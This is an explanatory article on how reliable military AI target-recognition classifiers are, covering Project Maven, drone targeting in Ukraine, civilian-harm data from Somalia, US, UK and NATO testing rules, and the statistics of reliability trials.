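The comparison also leaves out speed. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had trouble saying whether algorithms were better than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also thought the comparison unfair, because software can search far more territory than people can and pass anything suspicious to them for checking. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second, a difference that a test with no time limit would not have measured.

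None of these figures describes Maven as it was in 2026. The most recent evidence is about ships. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson has since learned of many problems, and describes the accuracy as lower than anyone would want despite the enormous amount of data.

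### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a smaller test of an experimental program. The program had performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90% confident, and he blamed the training data.

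The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed in this test, so it can't show which of them lowered performance. The radar experiments with different viewing angles suggest that the angle alone could lower it a great deal. Simpson did not name the system or give the number of images, and his "maybe" suggests that he was rounding.

The confidence figure is more worrying than the accuracy, because it means that withholding low-confidence answers would not have worked. If 90% was the average confidence, at least half of the answers must have had a confidence above 80%. With fewer, the average would have been below 90% even if all of those answers were at 100%. Only a quarter of all answers were right, so a rule that accepted answers above 80% would have passed at least one wrong answer for every right one, even if it passed every right answer.

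For radar, Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with those in the training data. That safeguard might have caught this problem, because it does not rely on the confidence score.

### Camouflage and jamming in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies build drones that can find and follow targets automatically. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one such company, Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to do better in large offensives, when vehicles have to move in the open.

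Matviyuk did not give an exact figure, a sample size or the performance of human operators on the same video. It is unclear whether "capture" refers to detecting a target or to keeping the drone locked on to it. His statement is still useful because a company that sells such drones has no obvious reason to understate their performance, and because it covers missed targets, which accuracy figures often leave out. If software reports only clearly visible vehicles, 95% of its reports might be correct even though it misses most of the enemy's vehicles.

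The low detection rate helps explain why a human operator always orders the strike at Aero Center. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times described the same practice. If the software misses a camouflaged vehicle, the operator can still look for it in the video.

Jamming makes that arrangement harder to keep because it can cut the radio link that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, even when the camera image is clear. To avoid this, many Ukrainian drones now connect to their operators through a long fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps a person in control, so the drone does not need a better classifier. Manson notes that the US military does not expect cables to work in a war over Taiwan and bases its argument for autonomous weapons on this.

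Drones can also cope with jamming by comparing the ground below them with stored images of their route, which removes the need for satellite navigation but depends on how old the images are. In April 2024, an unnamed source told CNN that some of Ukraine's long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data, and could strike within metres of the intended point despite jamming. Ukraine was then using long-range drones against Russian oil refineries, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. The report is therefore evidence that machine vision can help a drone navigate under jamming, but not that it can pick out a camouflaged vehicle.

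Recognising a moving target from the drone itself has proved difficult. Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US military is trying to develop. She attributes this only partly to poor recognition. Developers also struggled to fit the software to many kinds of drone, algorithms arrived late, and some companies preferred their own algorithms to Maven's. In March 2026 she described two autonomous weapons intended for the Pacific, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash, as not quite ready.

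### Small boats and sea spray

According to Manson, a single drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat that has only one lens. Software can do little about this, because the drop may cover the whole target. A second lens would help if it were far enough from the first that one splash wouldn't hit both.

Some failures at sea have causes other than bad data. In one test that Manson describes, a boat was towing an autonomous boat out to sea when the autonomous boat accidentally switched into self-driving mode. It turned, threw the tow boat's captain into the water and headed towards him. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. A better classifier might not have prevented this, because the boat should not have been driving itself.

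Some people in the US military are prepared to accept less accurate classifiers at sea. They told Manson that civilian ships would have time to leave a declared war zone, so software there would only need to detect a vessel, not identify it. Detection is easier than classification, but it is enough only if all the vessels left in the zone are hostile. Software that only detects vessels would not distinguish a target from an American vessel or a fishing boat that stayed behind.

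### Did Maven make strikes more accurate?

The military's case for AI rests partly on mistakes that people make without it. Manson told Democracy Now! that Col. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven until 2021, argued that AI would make war more precise by helping people do their jobs better. In August 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had introduced AI for drone video sooner. Another member told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that he saw kill friendly forces in 2011.

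These arguments are plausible but hypothetical, since nobody can rerun the strikes. Maven's detection of the shepherd in under a second is better evidence, because the team tested the system on the actual video. However, it is one case, and the team may have chosen it because it went well.

The strongest published evidence concerns efficiency. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. In exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Commanders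 can use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

In November 2026, The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars challenged the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it had done so or had reduced harm. The article describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

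If Barakat's account is accurate, the classifier correctly identified a vehicle at Barisha, and the error was judging the people inside to be a threat. A vehicle detector cannot make that judgement, so a more sensitive one can increase civilian harm if its users treat each new detection as hostile.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The table gives Airwars' counts from his article, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and deaths per strike calculated from those counts.

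| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths is consistent with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes would therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike would account for the other 19.

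The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. One in seven is about 9 of 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of 153. The difference is about six percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14\times0.86}{64}+\frac{0.20\times0.80}{153}}\approx 0.054$$

or about five points. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. By the same token, the figures offer no support for the claim that strikes became more accurate.

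Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. At about the same time, his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and writes that the Pentagon discloses too little to establish AI's role across many cases. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version that Airwars published, notes that the number of strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria is classified.

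Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures on accuracy or harm.

The US military may not have the records to determine how well these systems have performed. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of its use at any point in the targeting process, then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments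 of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

A fair comparison would require records of which strikes used AI, the software's output and what investigators later found at the site. It would also require similar strikes without AI, under the same rules of engagement. Even then, fewer civilian deaths per strike would not necessarily mean fewer in total. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

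### How a classifier gets new training data in the field

Retraining a model requires images of the new conditions, which militaries often fail to keep. When Project Maven began, the team found that several years of existing drone video were old, badly stored and incompatible with current systems. Later, when the team tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were erased after every mission. Part of the team's work was getting permission from other units to keep and share their sensor recordings.

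People then have to label the images, and a single algorithm may need 10,000 of them. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, but their work was inconsistent, and some grew so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial companies did better, to varying degrees. Labelling is still a problem, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for it.

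Analysts' corrections are a cheaper source of labels, but they catch false alarms more reliably than missed targets. An analyst can correct the software when it marks a rock as a tank. But if neither the software nor the analyst notices a camouflaged tank, the image may enter the new training set as an example of empty ground. Retraining on these corrections can therefore reduce false alarms while teaching the model to overlook the targets it was already missing. To avoid this, developers need some images for which they know the hidden vehicles' locations from another source.

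Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors set goals, developed software, tried it in a military exercise and collected feedback. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. MORSE Corporation tested the software continuously, and the programme sometimes gave several suppliers the same task to compare their results. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers.

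In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they consulted the developers, who quickly improved it for different kinds of weather. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed a loss of accuracy. This safeguard is sensible but depends on people noticing the problem. False alarms are visible on a screen, but a rise in missed targets may go unseen until someone finds the targets in another way.

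### How an update can make a classifier worse

An update that improves performance in new conditions can reduce it in old ones. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's average loss on the earlier images, $L_{\text{new}}$ its loss on the latest ones, and $q$ the share of new images in the training set. Retraining minimises

$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{old}}+q\,L_{\text{new}}$$

If developers train only on the new images, $q$ is 1 and the first term disappears. Training can then overwrite what the model needs for the old conditions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

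Suppose a tank detector trained on desert images has to work in snow, and its developers test each version on 1,000 desert images and 1,000 snow images.

| Version | Desert | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Retrained on snow only | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Retrained on both | 78% | 72% | 75% |

A team that tested only on snow would choose the second version, and its average result would also be better than the original's. But it misses twice as many desert tanks as the original, and the unit might not find out until it moved south or the snow melted.

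The simplest protection is to keep a sample of old images in every training set. Another is to average the old and new versions of the model, as in the infrared pedestrian study. Developers can also keep separate versions for different conditions if users can choose which algorithms to run, as they can in the Maven Smart System. Users then have to recognise when to switch, and neither version may suit patchy snow in spring. Developers should test every update on all the conditions the system still has to handle, and report each result separately. A new version may also need new approval before anyone uses it.

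The published accounts of Maven do not show whether its developers ran such checks after the six updates of 2017 or the overnight retraining for Ukraine. The pattern of failures suggests that adding one environment at a time did not produce algorithms that generalize to new ones. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms trained in the desert or the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine.

### Recent trials with soldiers and sailors

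The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and battlefield electronics, has been adapting its target recognition software for drones. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that the center had tested the software with an operational unit and used soldiers' feedback to improve its performance in the field. The Army trains the models on images from various environments so they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the center, said the purpose of working with soldiers was to adapt quickly to new missions.

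This approach addresses two weaknesses in the earlier cases, narrow training data and slow contact between developers and users. The Army has not published an accuracy figure, a false alarm rate or a comparison with the previous version. Feedback from soldiers can show whether a tool is useful, but it can't measure how many hidden vehicles both the soldiers and the software missed. A live flight test planned for Yuma Proving Ground, in Arizona, could measure that if the testers record where every target is. But Yuma is in a desert, so good results there would be weak evidence of how well the software works in snow or forest.

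In a press release about a demonstration for the US Navy, the software company Striveworks (2026) says that models moved quickly between different vessels and sensors, stayed accurate in various sea states, and needed only hours for retraining. Retraining in hours would remove much of the delay that hurt Maven in Ukraine. But the company doesn't report accuracy before or after retraining, the number of vessels or targets, or how the models performed in earlier conditions after each update. The demonstration is a reason to look for better evidence, such as these figures published by the Navy or an independent tester.

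## What reliability do defence rules demand?

American, British and NATO rules require military AI to be reliable, but none of the main ones sets a minimum score. They require testing in realistic conditions and leave the figures to whoever writes each system's requirements. In 2026 the Pentagon created a board that can waive many of its testing rules.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

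The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main US rule for weapons. It binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

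Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapons must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the previous version used the stricter "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a classifier will work against an opponent who adapts.

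The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A weapon that attacks a bus because a decoy or a bad image misled its classifier has failed, even if every part worked as designed. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it does not say what levels are acceptable. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the figures are supposed to be set elsewhere.

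If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request more operator input. This safeguard is a form of abstention, so it fails when the classifier is confidently wrong.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, do not. One particular formation of tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to attack any T-72 that its classifier recognises would be an autonomous weapon. A weapon's category can become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent after a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, and asks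 whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks.

The directive applies only to weapons. It probably excludes targeting platforms such as Maven, although a false entry in one can kill as many people as a faulty missile seeker.

The clauses quoted here may already be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security.

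### The manual for testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It applies to AI-enabled systems that the department acquires, whether or not they are weapons, so it can cover targeting software that the directive leaves out. It excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it would cover an image classifier inside Maven but not Claude.

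Of the four documents discussed here, the manual deals most directly with dirty data. It requires testers to keep an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The test set must allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs" and include examples unlike those in training.

The manual allows the developers' own test set to come from the same source as the training data, so that set could miss faults like the planted background patterns in the MSTAR experiment. The independent test set has a better chance of exposing such faults if testers collect the data somewhere else. They may also use synthetic data, which brings its own errors.

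Testers must also consider whether compressing a model for a different computer changes its performance, and must include attacks such as data poisoning in their tests. The manual requires test plans to report accuracy, precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (another name for detection probability), but sets no minimum for any of them.

The operational test office, which wrote the manual, has since shrunk. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025, and it has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The testing requirements may still apply to those programmes, but fewer independent experts will check the results.

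### British and NATO rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Systems must perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry must keep reviewing those limits as a system learns or moves to a new setting. This continuing review addresses distribution shift more directly than a single test before purchase would. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI.

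NATO adopted its reliability principle in 2021 and kept it in its revised AI strategy of 2024. The principle says that AI applications must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and that their safety, security and robustness must be tested and assured throughout their lives. It is a political commitment, and each ally has to turn it into its own rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Evidence required | Minimum score | Status |
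|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and US forces, for weapons | Realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | None | 2023 text, update ordered in June 2026 |
| US Manual 5000.101 | The same organisations, for AI systems they acquire | Independent test data, performance measures, a monitoring plan | None | In effect from December 2024 |
| UK JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Testing and risk assessment throughout a system's life | None | Published November 2024 |
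| NATO principle | NATO and its members, politically | Testing within defined uses | None | Adopted 2021, kept in 2024 |

### Where the numbers come from

Reliability figures belong in the specification for each system, because a single minimum score would not suit all military classifiers. A system that warns a ship's crew about incoming missiles can tolerate more false alarms than one that fires at vehicles near a town. An invented requirement might read: "The system shall detect a tank-sized vehicle at 3 kilometres in light rain with a probability of at least 90%, and raise no more than one false alarm per hour."

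If the requirement left out the range, the developer could test at 2 kilometres, where the infrared detector trained on US Army video was almost perfect, instead of at 3, where it was unreliable. If it did not limit false alarms, a system could meet it by reporting every rock as a tank.

The specification also has to say whether the system must pass in each condition or only on average. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of targets in clear air and 70% in fog, and that 80% of the test images show clear air. Its average is

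$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 70\%=90\%$$

The system passes a 90% requirement based on its average performance, but it would find only 70% of targets for a unit in a foggy valley.

Even a precise specification covers only the conditions its writers thought of. The White House memorandum reflects this by defining reliability and robustness separately. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", which a specification can list, while robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which no specification can list in full. The Pentagon's ethical principle on reliability requires testing only within a system's defined uses, so a classifier defined for desert use could satisfy it and still fail in snow.

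CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance and recommends revising them as a system develops.

### The Army's aim of 90–95% agreement

One of the few public reliability goals concerns agreement with humans rather than accuracy. During Dynamic Front, an exercise in Europe, US soldiers tried software that links reports of shipping, power cuts and deliveries to find signs of military preparations. Army officials said they aimed to raise agreement between AI and human assessments to as much as 90% to 95% across large sets of targets, according to Dagens's account of a media briefing. Col. Jeff Pickler, who commands one of the Army's task forces in Europe, said the Army might have to process more than 1,500 targets a day in Europe.

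Agreement measures how often two answers match, and both can be wrong. Let $h$ be the share of cases that people get right, $A$ the share on which the software agrees with them, and $a$ the software's accuracy. The two can differ in accuracy by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree:

$$h-(1-A)\;\le\; a\;\le\; h+(1-A)$$

Suppose people are right 84% of the time, as analysts were when the 18th Airborne Corps compared them with Maven. Software that agreed with them 90% of the time, as the Army's target requires, could be right anywhere from 74% to 94% of the time. Software that copied all their answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%, but perfect software would miss the target because it would agree with them only 84% of the time.

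High agreement is also easy to reach when targets are rare. If analysts mark 50 of 1,000 sites as targets and the software marks none, the two agree on 950 sites, or 95%. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

Here $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side marks a target. In the example, $A_e$ is also 0.95, so kappa is 0, which correctly shows that the software contributed nothing.

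Analysts and software may also agree because they rely on the same bad record. If both had used the database that listed the school in Minab as a military site, they would have agreed on the wrong answer. Agreement can rise, too, when tired analysts accept whatever the software suggests. The Army could reduce that effect by having analysts record their own answer before seeing the software's.

Comparing the software's answers with people's is still useful for finding cases to check. At 1,500 targets a day, 90–95% agreement leaves 75 to 150 disagreements, which staff could investigate with new evidence. To measure accuracy, the Army would also have to check a sample of the cases on which people and software agreed.

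### When an updated model needs new approval

Classifiers often need retraining for a new theatre, so an approved model may change within weeks. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

Suppose the three officials approve a tank-hunting drone for the desert, and its developers later retrain the classifier for snow. The drone would probably need a new review because its environment has changed substantially. If the first approval had covered both desert and snow, the developers would still have to test the new model but might not need the officials to approve it again. A broad approval can save time later, but it is justified only if the first tests covered everything it allows. The directive does not specify how much retraining makes an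 algorithm substantially different.

Smaller changes still require testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Maven's experience in Ukraine shows why this is needed.

The manual also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers must identify the regression tests each retrained model needs. These repeat earlier tests to see whether anything has become worse, and can reveal catastrophic forgetting. Testers must also make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data promptly, and support ways to return to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

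The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement (one set by the department, not Congress) that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as listing test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks".

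The directive and the manual are department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of what they require, but it can't waive the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production. That law may not cover a software update to a small drone.

War on the Rocks reports that the strategy also calls for adopting the newest general-purpose models within 30 days of their release. The manual does not cover generative models, so this deadline applies to the models with the weakest testing rules. The June memorandum ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. It also called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

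The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has asked companies for a system that can test AI models as they come out. Michael Peck of Defense News reported that the system must simulate "operational stress and network degradation" in a way that testers can repeat. A tester could, for example, delay some messages by ten seconds, drop a tenth of the others, and give two models the same damaged data. The system would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, which could supply the human baseline that the Maven team lacked. But a test that delays messages does not measure how well a model handles other sources of dirty data, such as fog, decoys or wrong labels.

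The Pentagon has few people to put its principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. At that time, the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

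GAO also surveyed ten AI projects, including some for recognising targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said the requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. An unmonitored classifier can get worse for months before anyone notices. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 378.

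GAO recommended that the department address the staffing gap and give the council a formal charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both recommendations. However, officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

### Faster fielding or more testing?

Slow approval can also kill people, because a base without a working counter-drone system is in danger while it waits. In September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memo allows interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and stops services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

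A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose that the current detector finds 50% of incoming drones. A new version should find 80%, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and finds only 20%. If the base installs it without further testing, the expected detection rate is

$$0.9\times 80\%+0.1\times 20\%=74\%$$

On average the base is safer with the new version, but the calculation counts only missed drones. If the hidden fault made the system shoot at airliners, a 10% chance of that fault would be far too high.

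Supporters of faster approval can also point out that opponents change their camouflage and jamming in less time than a long approval takes. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation to connect software to a government network can take 12 to 18 months. By then, the conditions in which a classifier was tested may no longer exist.

However, letting the board waive tests does not remove the main causes of delay, which the same analysis identifies as shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and test facilities. It also notes that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

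Supporters of more testing argue that it speeds adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they don't trust, as the troops in Somalia did with the first version of Maven. Testing can also find problems that users will miss, such as an increase in undetected targets. War on the Rocks adds that the last public comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether the software has improved.

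More testing also has drawbacks. If every retrained model needed a full field trial, units would keep using old models they knew were worse. Laboratory tests also miss many faults that appear only in use, so at some point developers learn more from limited, supervised use than from another month of testing.

The best compromise depends on what happens when the classifier is wrong. The directive already calls for testing in proportion to the consequences of an unintended attack, and it exempts some supervised defences against incoming weapons from senior review. An update to a drone detector that only sounds an alarm could go into use after a day of regression tests, but a model that selects targets to destroy should first pass an independent test in the conditions where it will operate. A board that can waive either test needs to keep this distinction, but the power to waive "any" departmental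 requirement does not oblige it to do so.

### What the law of armed conflict adds

The board can't waive the law of armed conflict. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Those who plan an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties to distinguish civilians and take feasible precautions.

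Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one. If there is doubt whether a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

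None of these rules specifies a probability, so a classifier's 90% confidence does not settle whether an attack is lawful. The figure may be badly calibrated, and even if it is well calibrated, it applies only to what the image shows, not to whether the people in a vehicle are soldiers or farm workers.

An attacker with poor data must still do what is feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile may have to rely on one noisy radar track, but planners preparing a strike on a fixed building can usually get a new satellite image, compare it with public maps or wait for fog to clear. Commanders' legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In a case like Minab, lawyers could disagree about whether the analyst's 2019 note, kept in a separate system, was reasonably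 available.

The law also affects where commanders may use a classifier. An attack is indiscriminate if the weapon can't be directed at a specific military objective. A drone that reliably separates tanks from lorries in open desert might be lawful there but unlawful in a town, where its classifier confuses tanks with buses. The directive requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review needs test results for the places where commanders will use the weapon, because lawyers can't use an average score to judge whether it can distinguish civilians there.

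In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to allow for future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a future system starts an attack itself, the person monitoring it will have to notice doubtful data and intervene before the weapon reaches its target.

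## How much testing would show that a classifier is reliable enough?

If a classifier completes 22 independent trials without a failure in one set of conditions, testers can be 90% confident that it is at least 90% reliable in those conditions. Testing it in all the weather and at all the angles and ranges where it may be used can take thousands of trials. No number of trials can show that it will remain reliable if an opponent changes methods after the test.

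### From a requirement to a number of trials

Take the requirement to detect a tank-sized vehicle at 3 kilometres in light rain at least 90% of the time. In each trial a drone approaches one vehicle, and the trial succeeds if the system reports it. If the system's true reliability is $R$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $R^n$. For a confidence level $C$, testers need a run so long that a system with a reliability of only $R$ would achieve it with a probability of at most $1-C$:

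$$R^n\le 1-C\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

With $R$ and $C$ both at 0.9, the formula gives 21.9, so the team needs 22 trials. Jose (2023) describes this formula, the success run theorem, as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size for pass-or-fail data. A confidence level of 90% means that a system with a reliability below 90% would pass the test less than 10% of the time. This differs from the probability that a system that passed is reliable enough, which also depends on how reliable such systems usually are.

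| Reliability | Confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. If the plan allows $k$ failures, $n$ must be large enough that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^i R^{\,n-i}\le 1-C$$

One failure in 22 trials lowers the confidence in 90% reliability from 90% to 66%. Adding 16 trials to reach 38 doesn't restore the 90% confidence, because it gives the system a second chance to pass. A system that is exactly 90% reliable would pass this two-stage test 14% of the time instead of 10%. The team therefore has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. Accendo Reliability likewise advises against changing the confidence level after a failure.

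A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that detects 95% of vehicles misses half as many as the requirement permits, but it would get through 22 trials without a failure only 32% of the time. A test that allowed up to five failures in 91 trials would give the same confidence and pass this system 70% of the time.

If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, 2.3 hours of testing without one would show with 90% confidence that the system meets a limit of one per hour.

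### Why video frames are not separate trials

Counting each video frame as a separate trial can overstate a classifier's reliability, because frames from the same clip are not independent. A drone that films one tank for ten seconds at 30 frames per second records 300 frames. If the classifier gets them all right, the formula appears to show 99% reliability at 95% confidence.

But the binomial rule assumes independent trials, as JMP's *Statistical Details for the Reliability Demonstration Calculator* (2021), part of a statistics program's manual, makes clear. Successive frames show the same tank against the same background, in the same light and from almost the same angle, so a classifier that gets one frame right will usually get the next one right too. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for any two frames, $n$ frames are worth roughly this many independent ones:

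$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about two independent trials, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they are equivalent to fewer than ten. Filming for longer barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent trials can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Counting each approach as one trial is safer. A trial succeeds if, for example, the system reports the tank within five seconds. The team then needs 299 approaches for the 99% claim. These should involve different vehicles, places and days, because repeated approaches to one tank in one field would also give results similar to each other.

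### Covering the operating conditions

Suppose the system must work in five kinds of weather, at four viewing angles, at three ranges and in two sensor modes. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, or 2,640 trials at 22 each. Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence in every combination would take 35,880 trials.

With so many separate tests, some results will be misleading by chance. A classifier that is just under 90% reliable in every combination would still pass in about 12 of the 120, and one that is 99% reliable in every combination would have at least one failure in about 24 of them.

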